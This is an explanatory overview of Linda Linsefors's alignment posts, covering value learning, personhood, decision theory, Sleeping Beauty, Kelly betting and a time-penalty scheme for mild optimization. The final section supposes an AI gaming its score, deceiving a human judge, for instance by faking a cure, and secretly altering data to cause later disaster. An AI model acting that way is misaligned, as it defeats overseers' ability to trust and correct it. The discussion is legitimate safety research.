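# Linda Linsefors's posts on open alignment questions and agent foundations

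## Who Linda Linsefors is and what she asked about human values

Linda Linsefors is a physicist and AI safety researcher. She helps organize AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small teams work part-time on a research project. In comments collected on the Alignment Forum as *All of Linda Linsefors's Comments + Replies*, she tells applicants that joining a team means committing at least ten hours a week. Since the 2010s she has also posted proposals, puzzles and notes on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, and on the Alignment Forum, its sister site for technical work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people want). Most of her posts are a page or two long and drew a handful of comments, and she often labels them speculative.

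Linsefors published her main research posts in this order:

- By September 2017: *Suggested solution to The Naturalized Induction Problem*, about a learner that treats itself as part of the world it learns about.
- September 2017, both on the same day: *Call for cognitive science in AI safety* and *Extensive and Reflexive Personhood Definition*.
- After September 2017: *The Mad Scientist Decision Problem*; *Probability is fake, frequency is real* and *Repeated (and improved) Sleeping Beauty problem*, on probability for agents who may wake more than once; *Non-resolve as Resolve*; *Generalized Kelly betting*; and *Optimization Regularization through Time Penalty*, which proposes charging an AI for the time it takes.
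- 30 June 2025: *Circuits in Superposition 2*, with Lucius Bushnaq.
- Second half of 2025: *Rotations in Superposition*, a follow-up to the June post.

She has also written about blackmail between agents.

### Agents, goals and decisions

Linsefors's posts from before 2025 are mostly about agent foundations, the study of what agents, goals, beliefs and decisions are. Researchers study these questions because AI alignment may depend on the answers. Much of this research starts from the utility function, which gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. For each possible act, the agent multiplies each outcome's number by its probability and adds up the results. It then chooses the act with the highest total.

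Textbook versions of this picture put the agent outside the world. In *Naturalized Induction*, Bensinger (2020) calls such reasoners "Cartesian" because they assume a strict boundary between themselves and their environment. A real AI is an embedded agent, a physical part of the world it reasons about and acts on. That world can also contain someone who predicts the agent, which causes problems for decision theory. Decision theory studies what *Decision Theory FAQ*, a primer by the LessWrong user crazy88 and a co-author (2013), describes as "optimal" or "rational" choice.

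The standard example is Newcomb's problem. A demon who predicts people's choices correctly 99 times in 100 sets out two boxes. One holds $1,000. The other is closed, and holds $1 million if she predicted that you would take it alone, or nothing if she predicted that you would take both.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), you choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. The demon has already filled the closed box or left it empty, and nothing you do now changes that. If *p* is the probability that the million is there, taking only the closed box is worth *p* × $1,000,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever *p* is, so a CDT agent takes both.

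Under evidential decision theory (EDT), you choose the act you would most like to learn you had chosen. Learning that you took one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 in expectation. Learning that you took both is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000, so an EDT agent takes one box.

An agent using updateless decision theory (UDT) follows the policy that looked best before any observations. With a closed box, the calculation is the same as in EDT and so is the choice. UDT and EDT agents choose differently if the demon makes the box transparent and you can see the million inside. Your choice now gives no evidence about the contents, so an EDT agent compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and takes both boxes. A UDT agent still compares policies. People who take one box even when they can see the money nearly always find a million in it, and people who take both nearly always find it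 empty, so the UDT agent leaves the $1,000.

Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether that is wise. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a reply to a paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that taking both transparent boxes is the rational choice because it guarantees an extra $1,000, while granting that almost everyone who takes one box leaves with a million. Yudkowsky and Soares think the million is what matters, because they judge a pattern of behaviour by how well the agent who has it does. The two sides disagree about whether rationality is a property of the act, given what is already in the boxes, or of the disposition that the demon read beforehand.

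### The call for cognitive science

All three theories take the agent's preferences as given. Linsefors doubted that anyone could do this for humans. She opens her call by asking what human preferences really are, what generates them, what they are made of, and what structure lies behind them. She wrote that she felt more drawn to these questions the more she realised that an AI take-off, a rapid increase in AI capabilities, might actually happen. The questions bear directly on value learning, in which an AI infers what people want instead of being given a fixed goal. She argued that we should have a clearer idea of what "values" and "want" mean before telling a powerful AI to work out our values and act on them.

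Linsefors used her own values as evidence. She wrote that she had a good idea of her preferences within her lived experience and a little beyond it, but thought it extremely dangerous to extrapolate from there to the vast range of possible futures. She described her values as inconsistent, conflicting, and changing over time, and added that nobody fully understands how the brain works.

Each of these ordinary admissions creates a specific problem for value learning. If someone's preferences are inconsistent, there may be no utility function to learn. For example, if a person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, their utility function *u* would need *u*(A) > *u*(B) > *u*(C) > *u*(A), which is impossible because no number is larger than itself. Any function an AI settles on will override at least one of the three preferences. If values change over time, a good function might exist for each year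 of a person's life, but somebody would still have to decide which year counts. The worry about extrapolation resembles fitting a curve to a few points, since many functions agree on every choice a person has ever faced but disagree wildly about futures that nobody has faced.

Psychologists may not have the answer, because they could describe a conflict between two preferences in complete detail and still leave open which one an AI should honour. Linsefors did not claim that they did. She called herself "just a physics and math nerd" and said she did not know whether her questions were open problems or whether some separate community had answered them long ago.

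Her second project for psychologists was a case study of friendliness in agents that already exist: humans, subsystems of the brain, and organisations. She asked which mechanisms in the human brain make us care about others, and whether anyone could replicate them. This requires less than a theory of value does, because an engineer might copy a mechanism that produces care without first settling what preferences are.

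She also said that technical safety researchers should not try to set the agenda for the psychologists in this collaboration. Researchers in both fields should follow their own curiosity and share information with each other.

Alexander Appel, Holden Lee and a user called somnulence logencia cosigned the post. Linsefors explained that she had written it alone and had asked others to sign, if they agreed, for the signalling value. LessWrong's moderators then moved it from the front page to her personal blog on the site, because they reserved the front page for ideas and kept calls to action off it. When a reader asked whether a similar post built around ideas would be allowed there, a moderator answered that arguing for conclusions about AI or cognitive science was fine, and pointed to Linsefors's personhood post of the same day. Linsefors asked only whether a new title would be enough.

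Kaj Sotala, an AI safety researcher, had made much the same case at more length earlier in 2017, and linked to it under her post. He wanted more people with a background in psychology or cognitive science to work on safety, and one of his four reasons was that nobody can yet define human values well enough to program them. Philosophers have looked for explicit moral principles for some 2,500 years without agreeing on any. They haven't even managed to define "man" by rules that resist counterexamples, yet people use the concept easily, apparently because the brain builds a complicated statistical model of what counts as one. Sotala thought moral concepts probably work the same way, so an AI would need a similar kind of model, and psychologists could help work out which one.

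One critic answered that what people believe is good tells us little about what is good. Sotala replied that moral philosophers also offer arguments and see which ones survive, so some degree of truth by consensus may be unavoidable. Another critic disagreed, because an agreed answer might not exist, and might not bind anyone who rejected it. The critics have the stronger argument about moral truth. Their objection applies less to Linsefors's call, because she asked what human preferences are and did not claim that they are correct.

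A commenter who had moved from computer science through mathematics to psychology and philosophy raised a different, practical objection. The commenter agreed with Sotala that the field neglects psychology, but suspected that it should. They argued that everyone has a mind and so has opinions about minds, many of them badly wrong, and that training in psychology does not teach the precision AI safety needs, whereas mathematics does. They also feared that an appealing story about psychology would encourage underprepared people to do dangerous AI research. A cognitive science student later disputed the premise, saying that more than 60% of their own courses were in mathematics, AI or computer science.

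The objection concerns whom to train, and Sotala conceded that machine learning was better to study for safety researchers choosing between the two. The objection applies less to Linsefors, who wanted mathematicians and psychologists to work together, so no one person had to be both.

### Who counts as a person

To serve people's preferences, an AI also has to know who counts as a person. In *Extensive and Reflexive Personhood Definition*, Linsefors acknowledged that the best solution might be to find out what consciousness is and point to that. In case this proves impossible, she tried an extensional definition, which defines a concept by pointing at examples instead of describing it.

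She saw three advantages in learning from examples. It is close to ordinary supervised learning, so progress there would carry over. People can teach a concept that they recognise but cannot define, and can keep adding examples after the AI is running. Examples also do not depend on a particular ontology, or inventory of what the world contains. The drawback is that no set of examples is ever complete, so the AI must keep learning forever and needs an endless supply of them.

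Her solution was to let persons supply the examples. The designers give the AI the goal of optimising for everyone's combined preferences. They also build in the idea that a person is a process that can be modelled as an agent with beliefs and desires, and the assumption that persons are better than chance at judging who else is a person. They add a crude starting detector, such as a program that recognises human faces or one particular human the AI can ask. The AI then asks known persons who else is a person, because it cannot serve everyone's preferences without knowing who everyone is. Over time the category could grow to include aliens, emulated human brains or non-human animals. If enough persons cared about a being outside the category, the AI would pick up their concern and could protect that being too.

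Condorcet's jury theorem, which Linsefors did not invoke, shows how much the argument depends on the assumption that persons beat chance. If 101 judges each get a yes-or-no question right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority gets it right about 98% of the time. If they all share one prejudice, the majority does no better than a single judge. Linsefors admitted that humans had been "embarrassingly slow" to conclude that all humans are persons, though she thought we seem to get there eventually. Shared errors would produce that kind of slowness.

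She did not think the scheme was safe, and gave two ways it could fail. First, persons will disagree about who else is a person, and the AI might settle on a perverse but stable answer, such as a small cult whose members firmly believe that only they are real. If a group is stable when most of its members accept everyone inside it and nobody outside it, then both humanity and the cult could be stable, and the rule doesn't favor the larger group. Second, someone might cheat by writing many simple programs that share his opinions and convincing the AI that each of them is a person. Under the jury arithmetic, a thousand copies of one opinion count as one, but the AI would have to notice that they are copies.

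The only reply raised another danger, that the AI might change people so that they want things that are easy to provide. Linsefors had set this problem aside in a footnote. Part of her believed that separating the learning of preferences from their optimisation would easily solve it, and part of her believed that nobody could begin to solve it without understanding what preferences are. In another footnote she doubted that "preference" is a good concept for humans at all, and referred to her call for cognitive science. The personhood scheme therefore depends on an answer to the question she had asked psychologists the same day.

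*Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) takes the more usual approach of looking for conditions for personhood, including agency and self-awareness. It concludes that if AI systems are persons, trying to control and align them may be ethically untenable. Linsefors's scheme leaves that question to a vote.

### Minds, texts and networks

In 2025 and 2026 most alignment research consists of experiments on large language models, and cognitive science plays a minor role as a source of ideas. Of Linsefors's questions, the one about what makes humans care has lasted best. One proposal, self-other overlap, draws on empathy research and involves training a model to represent others much as it represents itself. Linsefors has argued against treating overlap as a single setting, because a network has very many sub-circuits and raising the overlap in some of them, without hurting performance, would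 be enough. Steve Byrnes, who studies how the brain produces social instincts, granted that thousands of separate settings might be useful but wanted details. Some researchers doubt that instincts are the main source of morality. They think people learn much of it from the surrounding culture, in which case a model trained on human writing could learn it too.

In a later note, Linsefors discussed someone's suggestion to her that an AI could be taught human values by training it on legal texts. She set aside how this would be done technically, but was fairly sure that legal texts were the wrong data. A webcomic had helped her see that law is a poor representation of most of what we care about, because it was never meant to be one. This seems right as far as it goes. Legislators and judges write mostly about conflicts, so a value that nobody disputes, such as the pleasure of a friend's company,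 rarely appears in legal texts.

*Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* (2026) argues the opposite, that statutes and court decisions can "coach" AI systems, because lawmakers and courts have spent centuries governing relationships among humans and working on problems close to alignment. The two positions are partly compatible, since a model might learn from case law how to treat people whose interests collide but learn little about what those people want from life.

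Linsefors has since moved towards interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. In *Circuits in Superposition 2*, she and Bushnaq corrected an earlier account of how a network can run more small circuits than its neurons would seem to allow. They found that the maximum number of circuits grows roughly with the square of the network's width, whereas the number of features it can store grows exponentially. *Rotations in Superposition* tested hand-set weights, with less encouraging results: in a network 1,000 neurons wide, even about 500 circuits of four neurons each were hard to fit without the errors growing out of control.

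## How an agent inside the world should learn and assign probabilities

Naturalized induction is the problem of how an embedded agent should learn. Bensinger considers it unsolved and says the learner must treat itself, its data and its hypotheses as physical things, like everything else it believes in.

The usual starting point is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every computer program that could have produced the learner's observations. A program *n* bits long starts with weight 2^(−*n*), so shorter programs count for more. The learner drops each program that gets an observation wrong and predicts with the rest. After 0101010101, for example, a program that prints 01 forever still fits, and so does one that prints those ten digits and then only 1s. If the program that switches to 1s is 20 bits longer, it has about a millionth of the weight, so the learner expects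 a 0 next.

Solomonoff induction puts the learner outside its world. Every hypothesis it considers is a computer program, but no program can carry out the method in full, so no hypothesis describes a world with the learner in it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out a related problem for real machines. An agent inside its environment is smaller than the environment and cannot store even one accurate, detailed model of it, whereas Bayesian reasoning starts from a large collection of such models. AIXI, the theoretical agent built on Solomonoff induction, also cannot represent its own destruction. Researchers call this the anvil problem, because AIXI might drop an anvil on its own hardware and expect its observations to continue.

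In Filan's interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy, an alignment researcher, describes a problem that more memory would not fix. A Solomonoff hypothesis has to predict what the learner sees, so besides the laws of physics it needs rules that translate particles and fields into the pixels of a camera. Those rules are far more complicated than the laws. Now suppose someone throws a towel over the camera. One hypothesis is that ordinary physics holds until all the pixels go black, and then some constant of nature changes. A physicist would dismiss this immediately, because no sane law of physics depends on whether a particular camera is covered. But "all pixels black" is a very simple event in the learner's data, so the hypothesis is barely longer than the correct one, and the learner takes it seriously.

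A natural fix is to describe the world from outside and then look for the learner in it. Caspar Oesterheld's *Naturalized induction – a challenge for evidential and causal decision theory* gives a small example with five possible worlds that are initially equally likely. Two contain no agents, and a third contains no agent who sees what you see. The other two each contain one agent who does, so each gets probability 1/2. Suppose the agent goes left in one of these worlds and right in the other. You can then infer from your own choice which world you live in, so an EDT agent will pick the action taken in the better world, though it cannot cause that world to exist.

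This example is easy because it assumes we know which physical processes are agents. Oesterheld doubts that there is any objective fact about whether a physical process runs a particular algorithm, and decisions can depend on the answer. For example, you and a similar agent might be in separate rooms, each with a button. Your button creates 1 unit of value and the other agent's destroys 50. If the other agent also counts as you, you might be the one with the harmful button, so you should not press. If the other agent doesn't count as you, a CDT agent in your position presses, but an EDT agent still refrains because she expects the other agent to make the same choice.

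### Linsefors's proposal and a later one

The LessWrong entry for Linsefors's own solution contains only a link to the site's older address. A commenter on the entry objected that the proposal amounts to EDT and would therefore do poorly in cases like the smoking lesion.

In that case, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. The lesion always causes cancer, and nothing else does. Suppose half of all people have the lesion, and 80% of them smoke, compared with 20% of everyone else. Smoking has a utility of 1 and cancer has a utility of −100. An EDT agent reasons that smokers have an 80% chance of cancer and abstainers have a 20% chance, so she values smoking at 1 − 80 = −79 and abstaining at −20, and she abstains. But abstaining cannot remove a lesion, so she gives up the pleasure of smoking without preventing cancer, whereas a CDT agent smokes.

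Oesterheld denies that such cases refute EDT. The usual defence is that the lesion presumably works through a craving. An agent who notices her craving already has evidence of the lesion, and smoking gives her no more. A learner that models itself ought to be good at noticing such things, so the defence suits Linsefors's purpose well. It fails only if the lesion influences the choice in a way the agent cannot detect.

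The commenter's other objection was that the proposal does not seem to maximize any natural score, as Linsefors had observed herself. This looks like the more serious problem, because a score would let researchers compare the agent's rule with others and work out how far each falls short. Without one, it is hard to say what the agent is good at. The commenter had earlier defined a "physicalist" score, in a CDT-like and an EDT-like version, but it required an extra parameter. They also suggested that a theory of logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about the results of computations you haven't finished, might give something more elegant.

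*Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, by Kosoy and Appel, later offered a formal theory of naturalized induction. The agent in this theory describes the universe from a bird's-eye view, searches it for places where its own source code is running, and expects to see the inputs the code receives there. The theory is based on infra-Bayesianism, which deals with worlds too complicated for any of the agent's hypotheses to describe fully.

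Kosoy's example is a learner that sees one digit, 0 or 1, each day. One of its hypotheses is right about the even days, but none fits the odd days. Ordinary Bayesian learning can then fail on the even days too, because a hypothesis that is wrong about them may end up with more probability by fitting the odd days slightly better. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can make no prediction about the odd days, because it uses a set of probability distributions instead of one. For each action, the agent calculates the expected value under the worst distribution in the set, then takes the action with the highest result.

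In a 2026 comment, Linsefors said she was fairly sure that one can adopt infra-Bayesianism's account of belief without its rule for choosing acts. In her view, the "paranoia" is all in that rule. Partial hypotheses do seem useful to someone who is not a pessimist, but the update rule may be harder to separate from the rule for choosing acts. Kosoy says that economists had already found an equivalent update rule and stated it in terms of preferences between policies.

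One of the physicalist theory's creators has said that the strongest objection to it concerns its "monotonicity principle". The principle roughly forbids an agent to prefer that a computation not run, but people strongly prefer that some things, such as torture, never happen.

### Sleeping Beauty

An agent that looks for itself in the world may find itself more than once. Philosophers study this situation through a puzzle that Adam Elga published in 2000. Researchers put Sleeping Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and on Tuesday, and a drug makes her forget the Monday waking. She knows all this in advance. The puzzle is how confident she should be, when she wakes, that the coin landed heads.

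Halfers answer 1/2. The coin is fair, and Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake at least once, so they think she learns nothing new about the coin when she wakes.

Thirders answer 1/3, and they account for most published positions, according to *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers* (Ackermans, 2026). Beauty could be in any of three situations: heads and Monday, tails and Monday, or tails and Tuesday. The two tails wakings feel identical, so she should think them equally likely. If someone told her it was Monday, she should think heads and tails equally likely, since the researchers could just as well toss the coin that evening. Each situation therefore gets 1/3. The self-indication assumption (SIA) gives the same answer, because it gives a possible world more weight the more observers in your situation it contains, and the tails world contains two wakings.

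Halfers who follow the philosopher David Lewis assign 1/2 to heads and Monday, 1/4 to tails and Monday, and 1/4 to tails and Tuesday. When Beauty learns that it is Monday, her confidence in heads must therefore rise to (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3, which is awkward because this holds even if nobody has tossed the coin yet.

Ackermans argues that Beauty learns something when she is woken. Suppose she has a lucid dream early on both mornings, however the coin lands. While dreaming, she knows nothing new about the coin and cannot tell which day it is, so she gives each of the four combinations of coin and day a probability of 1/4. When the researchers wake her, she can rule out heads and Tuesday. The other three combinations are still equally likely, so her probability for heads falls to 1/3. Even if she doesn't think the days equally likely, it must fall below 1/2, as long as she gave heads and Tuesday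 some chance. A halfer can reply that the puzzle is different if Beauty never dreams, but it is hard to see why a dream that reveals nothing about the coin should matter.

### Fair coins and many bets

Linsefors (2018), in *Probability is fake, frequency is real*, argued that the trouble in the Sleeping Beauty problem starts with the fair coin. People call a coin fair when it has a 50-50 chance of heads, but she took the world to be deterministic, so the coin will land one way or the other. In her view, the word "fair" has no meaning for a coin that someone flips only once. Beauty doesn't know whether she is in a heads world or a tails world, and Linsefors thought she should be allowed any prior, or starting probability.

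She gave a parallel from quantum mechanics. On the many-worlds view, measuring an electron's spin creates one branch of the world where the instrument reads "up" and one where it reads "down". Until you look, you don't know which branch you are in. Physicists assign probabilities to the branches using the Born rule, even though any prior might again seem allowed. The rule squares a number called the branch's amplitude, so amplitudes of 0.6 and 0.8 give probabilities of 0.36 and 0.64. Linsefors believed the rule because of how often each outcome had occurred in past experiments, and because the distribution of galaxies can be traced back to it.

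Gordon Seidoh Worley commented that a definite outcome does not prove determinism. If the coin had free will and decided at the last moment, it would still land heads or tails. He was right, but Linsefors's argument doesn't depend on determinism, only on the premise that not knowing how the coin will land isn't enough by itself to fix a probability.

Another reader, Shmi, objected that probability is a model and frequency is an observation, and that a model cannot be fake, only more or less useful. This objection is stronger, because frequencies alone cannot define a fair coin. In 100 flips, a fair coin gives exactly 50 heads only about 8% of the time. With more flips the proportion probably gets closer to half, but "probably" already relies on the concept that frequency was meant to define. The Born rule argument has the same problem. On the many-worlds view, every possible record of results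 occurs in some branch, so our record supports the rule only if we already think it unlikely that we are in a branch with misleading frequencies. Linsefors's claim is easier to defend if she means that people learn from frequencies which probabilities to use.

The reader Dacyn asked what it could mean to be allowed any prior, since people have the beliefs they have. Linsefors agreed that nobody chooses a prior. She used the word to mean an agent's actual starting beliefs, and said that no prior is wrong unless it gives the true outcome zero probability. She suspected that much of the confusion about anthropic puzzles, in which your evidence includes your own existence, comes from trying to solve a problem with too few constraints.

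Repeated trials make many priors harmless. Someone who expects 90% heads, as firmly as if they had seen nine heads in ten flips, will expect 50.4% after seeing 500 heads in 1,000 more flips. But giving every finite record a non-zero probability isn't always enough. In Kosoy's example of odd and even days, a learner that treats the odd days as a fair coin does this and can still go wrong.

In her last argument, about betting, Linsefors noted that someone with limited money should maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth at each bet, a policy known as the Kelly criterion. Every argument she had seen for this policy assumed many similar bets. She thought this was because probabilities only make sense over many samples.

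*Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* describes a game that tests this. You bet on 100 flips of a fair coin. Heads returns three times your stake, and tails loses it. Under the Kelly criterion, you stake a quarter of your money each time. If exactly half the flips are heads, you end with about 361 times your starting money, whereas staking half each time leaves you where you began. Staking everything each time almost certainly loses all your money, since you keep any only if all 100 flips are heads. But the expected value of staking everything is 1.5^100, or about 4 × 10^17 times your starting money, compared with roughly 130,000 times for Kelly.

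Someone who values every dollar equally should therefore stake everything, however many flips there are. Dacyn made this point in a comment on Linsefors's post, and *Why bet Kelly?* makes it too. So repeating the bet is not enough to justify the Kelly criterion, nor is it necessary, because someone whose utility grows with the logarithm of their wealth should stake a quarter of that wealth even on a single flip.

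### Beauty's journal

Linsefors published an improved Sleeping Beauty puzzle the same day, in which the experiment runs every week. Each Sunday a mysterious person flips a coin that is fair in Linsefors's sense, meaning that nobody involved can calculate the result and that heads and tails come up equally often over enough flips. After heads, Beauty wakes on Monday and then sleeps for the rest of the week. After tails, she wakes on Monday and Tuesday. Nobody explains this to her. She asks people in the street what day it is and writes their answers in a science journal.

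She soon notices that every Tuesday is followed by a Monday, while a Monday may be followed by either. In 100 weeks with 50 heads she makes 150 entries: 50 Mondays followed by a Monday, 50 Mondays followed by a Tuesday, and 50 Tuesdays. Each kind makes up a third of her days, and she finds no further pattern. Then she stops asking for a few days. Going by her journal, she assigns a probability of 1/3 to today being a Monday followed by a Monday, which would mean the coin landed heads.

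The journal illustrates the thirder answer, but a halfer can accept every entry in it. Shmi pointed out that an outsider who counts flips finds 50 heads in 100, while Beauty counts each tails flip twice. On this view, 1/2 and 1/3 are answers to different questions, so halfers and thirders have nothing to dispute. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) gives a reason to think that they do. Its outsider, Prince Probability, assigns 1/2 to heads while Beauty is in a sealed lab, but he doesn't know that she is awake, and she does. If he opened the lab at the hour of the wakings, on Monday or Tuesday chosen at random, he would find her awake in three of the four combinations of coin and day. One of those three is heads, so on finding her awake he would also assign 1/3 to heads.

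Linsefors needed the experiment to repeat because she thought a single run was ill-defined. Chris_Leong replied that Beauty could go through the experiment once with a coin whose 50-50 chance refers to the long run, and another reader proposed a coin that people had already flipped many times. Either version defines "fair" by frequency and leaves the original puzzle intact.

Another objection is that SIA also applies to agents who exist in several copies, which limits what the journal can show about it. Beauty is one person with a gap in her memory, so she can keep one journal. Each real copy would have its own, and it isn't clear how the copies should combine them.

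### Counting the same choice twice

At the end of her second post, Linsefors worried that agents who take their probabilities from the past will learn SIA, and that doing what has worked well in the past leads to EDT. Together, SIA and EDT double-count actions and produce the wrong policy.

An invented bet illustrates the problem. At every waking, Beauty may accept a bet that wins 1 if the coin landed tails and loses 3 if it landed heads. With SIA, she gives tails a probability of 2/3. With EDT, she reasons that if she accepts now, she will also accept at the other waking, so tails would win her 2 in total. She values accepting at (2/3)(2) − (1/3)(3) = +1/3, so she accepts. But the coin lands heads in half of all runs, so always accepting is worth (1/2)(2) − (1/2)(3) = −1/2 per run. The table adds another invented bet and the other combinations of decision theory and probability.

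| Value of accepting | Tails +1, heads −3 | Tails −10, heads +11 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual average per run | −1/2 | −4 1/2 |
| EDT, heads 1/3 (SIA) | **+1/3** | −9 2/3 |
| CDT, heads 1/3 | −1/3 | −3 |
| EDT, heads 1/2 | −1/2 | −4 1/2 |
| CDT, heads 1/2 | −1 | **+1/2** |

Beauty wakes twice if the coin lands tails, so a correct calculation must double either the weight of tails or the payoff, but not both. A thirder doubles the weight, and an EDT agent doubles the payoff.

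*Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) shows that thirders who use CDT always maximize their overall expected payout when the payoffs of separate wakings add up. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends the other sound pairing, halfing with EDT, and argues that CDT doesn't suit the problem. However, in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2015), Conitzer constructed a variant in which EDT agents accept bets that guarantee a loss, whether they are halfers or thirders. The argument requires that Beauty's choice be evidence about what she would do with different but "symmetric" information, which an EDT halfer could try to deny. *Sleeping Kelly* (Abramowitz, 2025) drops the assumption that Beauty should maximize expected winnings and shows that, under a betting strategy that is optimal in the long run, thirders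 are safe from guaranteed losses but halfers are not.

Linsefors's journal suggests that learning from the past doesn't have to lead to double counting. Suppose Beauty accepts the first bet in the table for 100 weeks, 50 of them heads, and records what she wins or loses at each waking. She will have 100 entries of +1 and 50 of −3, an average of −1/3, and will learn to refuse the bet. She double counts only if she records the whole week's result for every waking. She then has 100 entries of +2 and 50 of −3, an average of +1/3, and keeps losing money. She can avoid this by recording each week's result once, which gives an average of −1/2 per week, the number a UDT agent would use. Weekly records also work for bets whose payoff depends jointly on what she does at both wakings, so that neither waking has its own result.

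## Limiting an AI's optimization by charging it for time

An agent that learns well and assigns sensible probabilities can still do harm if its utility function omits something people care about. For example, a cleaning robot's utility might depend only on how little dust its sensors detect. With ordinary effort, the robot would clean the floor, but it might get the highest possible score by sealing the room so that nobody can enter. Researchers call this Goodharting, which means optimizing a measure so hard that it stops tracking what its designers wanted.

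Mild optimization, which Linsefors also calls optimization regularization, means pursuing a goal well enough without pushing it to the extreme. She argued that designers must get an AI's goal exactly right unless the AI optimizes mildly. In that case, they need only get it almost exactly right, which she believed was much easier.

In *Optimization Regularization through Time Penalty*, posted on 1 January 2019, she proposed a way to do this that she had worked out partly in discussions with John Maxwell and Stuart Armstrong. The AI maximizes

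*U*(*T*) − λ*T*

Here *T* is a time measured from when the AI starts optimizing, and *U*(*T*) scores the state of the world at that time. The score is bounded between *U*min and *U*max. The engineer chooses a positive number λ, the penalty for each unit of time, and the AI chooses *T* as part of its plan. Because *U* is bounded, the gains from more work eventually become smaller than the penalty for the extra time, and the AI stops.

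The formula also bounds *T*. An AI that stops immediately scores at least *U*min, and one that runs until *T* scores at most *U*max − λ*T*. Running until *T* is therefore worse than stopping immediately if *U*max − λ*T* is less than *U*min, so *T* can never exceed (*U*max − *U*min)/λ.

For example, suppose *U* = 1 − exp(−*T*/10), with *T* in hours. An extra hour adds about exp(−*T*/10)/10 to *U*, and the AI stops when this equals λ. At λ = 0.01, it stops after about 23 hours, with *U* at 0.90, well short of the 100-hour ceiling. At λ = 0.1, the AI does nothing because even the first hour would add less than λ to *U*.

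Linsefors let the AI choose *T* because designers don't know in advance when the gains will start to shrink. With a fixed deadline of 100 hours, the AI in the example would spend the last 77 raising *U* from 0.90 to 0.99995, the kind of effort for small gains that she wanted to avoid. With a fixed deadline of five hours, *U* would reach only 0.39.

One commenter asked how to set λ safely. The table compares the AI in the example with one that works ten times as fast and so has *U* = 1 − exp(−*T*).

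| λ | Ceiling | Original AI | AI ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 hours | stops at 46 hours, *U* = 0.99 | stops at 6.9 hours, *U* = 0.999 |
| 0.01 | 100 hours | stops at 23 hours, *U* = 0.90 | stops at 4.6 hours, *U* = 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 10 hours | does nothing | stops at 2.3 hours, *U* = 0.90 |

At every value of λ in the table, the faster AI pushes *U* closer to its maximum, even though it stops sooner at the two lower values. Goodharting depends on how far the AI pushes *U*, so a value of λ that keeps a weak AI mild may do little to restrain a strong one. Engineers would have to raise λ as the AI improved, so they would need to know how capable it was.

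### Why time?

Other researchers had tried to limit an AI's impact, meaning how much it changes the world, but Linsefors thought this was very hard. If the measure of impact depends on the AI's understanding of human values, it provides no extra safety when that understanding is wrong. A measure that doesn't depend on values seemed almost impossible to her, because the world can change in too many ways. Time, by contrast, is a single number that doesn't depend on values.

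A commenter asked why Linsefors thought attainable utility preservation, a recent impact measure, needed information about values. This method gives the AI a set of extra goals, which can be arbitrary, and penalizes an act by how much it changes the AI's ability to pursue each of them, compared with doing nothing. Smashing a vase is penalized if one of the extra goals is to put the vase on a shelf, even though nobody has told the AI that people like vases. So some impact measures do ignore values, but they can still miss harms, since an act may hurt someone badly without changing what the AI can do. Time is an even cruder guide to harm, and Linsefors granted that her time penalty does little about side effects that nobody has tried to specify.

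Linsefors wanted the penalty to count physical time rather than clock ticks or computing operations. Her intuition was that penalizing both thinking and acting would leave fewer loopholes. For example, an AI could keep its own operation count from rising by handing its work to another machine, but physical time would still pass.

Research on "speed priors", which favor computations that finish quickly, focuses only on the thinking. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* considers using them where mesa-optimization can occur, in which a trained system does some optimizing of its own. It describes it as unclear how well these ideas carry over from abstract models of computation to neural networks. Measuring time with a wall clock avoids this difficulty because the clock runs at the same rate whatever is doing the computing.

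But Linsefors thought physical time had a big problem. In relativity, observers who move differently disagree about which events are simultaneous, so "the state of the world at time *T*" has no single meaning. Two commenters thought this was fixable. One suggested using a reference frame centered on the AI at the start. An AI that travelled at 60% of the speed of light for 100 hours in that frame would experience only 80 hours, so it could not gain thinking time by travelling. The other suggested that the AI choose a region of spacetime around its starting point instead of a single number, and be penalized for the region's size or its boundary. This makes the search harder, but the AI is already searching through every possible course of action.

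### What happens after *T*

The formula gives the AI no reason to prefer any action once *T* has passed. Linsefors did not want to leave a strong optimizer without a goal, partly because someone might accidentally give it a tiny incentive, which it could then maximize forever.

An AI behaves worse if it is unsure whether *T* has passed. Suppose it assigns a one-in-a-million chance to its clock being wrong and *T* still being in the future. In the other 999,999 cases, nothing it does can affect its score, so it ranks its options as if the unlikely case were certain. Linsefors expected it to behave more and more crazily as that case becomes less likely, because it acts on ever stranger beliefs, such as that someone has tampered with every clock in the building.

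She therefore added a bonus for being switched off:

*U*(*T*) − λ*T* + P(the AI is off at time *T*)

She knew of no good objective definition of "off". Her best attempt was to count the AI as off at time *T* if a human from time 0, shown the world at time *T*, would agree that the AI and all its subagents and successors are off. Since this already relies on human judgment, she suggested making the bonus also depend on the human agreeing that the world is OK, meaning not significantly worse or in greater danger than at time 0. She acknowledged that this is a value statement, so the bonus would need some form of value learning, even though she had kept human values out of the penalty.

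One commenter offered a simpler definition, in which an AI is off if all its future outputs are zero. This works only if the AI has a clean boundary and has built no subagents. The commenter also argued that a world can look fine at *T* and still contain the cause of a later disaster. For example, the AI might have altered physics data so that people later destroy the world with an experiment they believe is safe.

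Another danger is that the AI will try to fool the human judge. A commenter who liked the time penalty as an extra precaution thought it might help here, because honesty may take the AI less time than deception. But that depends on the task, since faking a cure for a disease well enough to satisfy a viewer could take far less time than finding one. The commenter also suggested making the AI indifferent to the human's decision, so that the AI gains nothing by influencing it.

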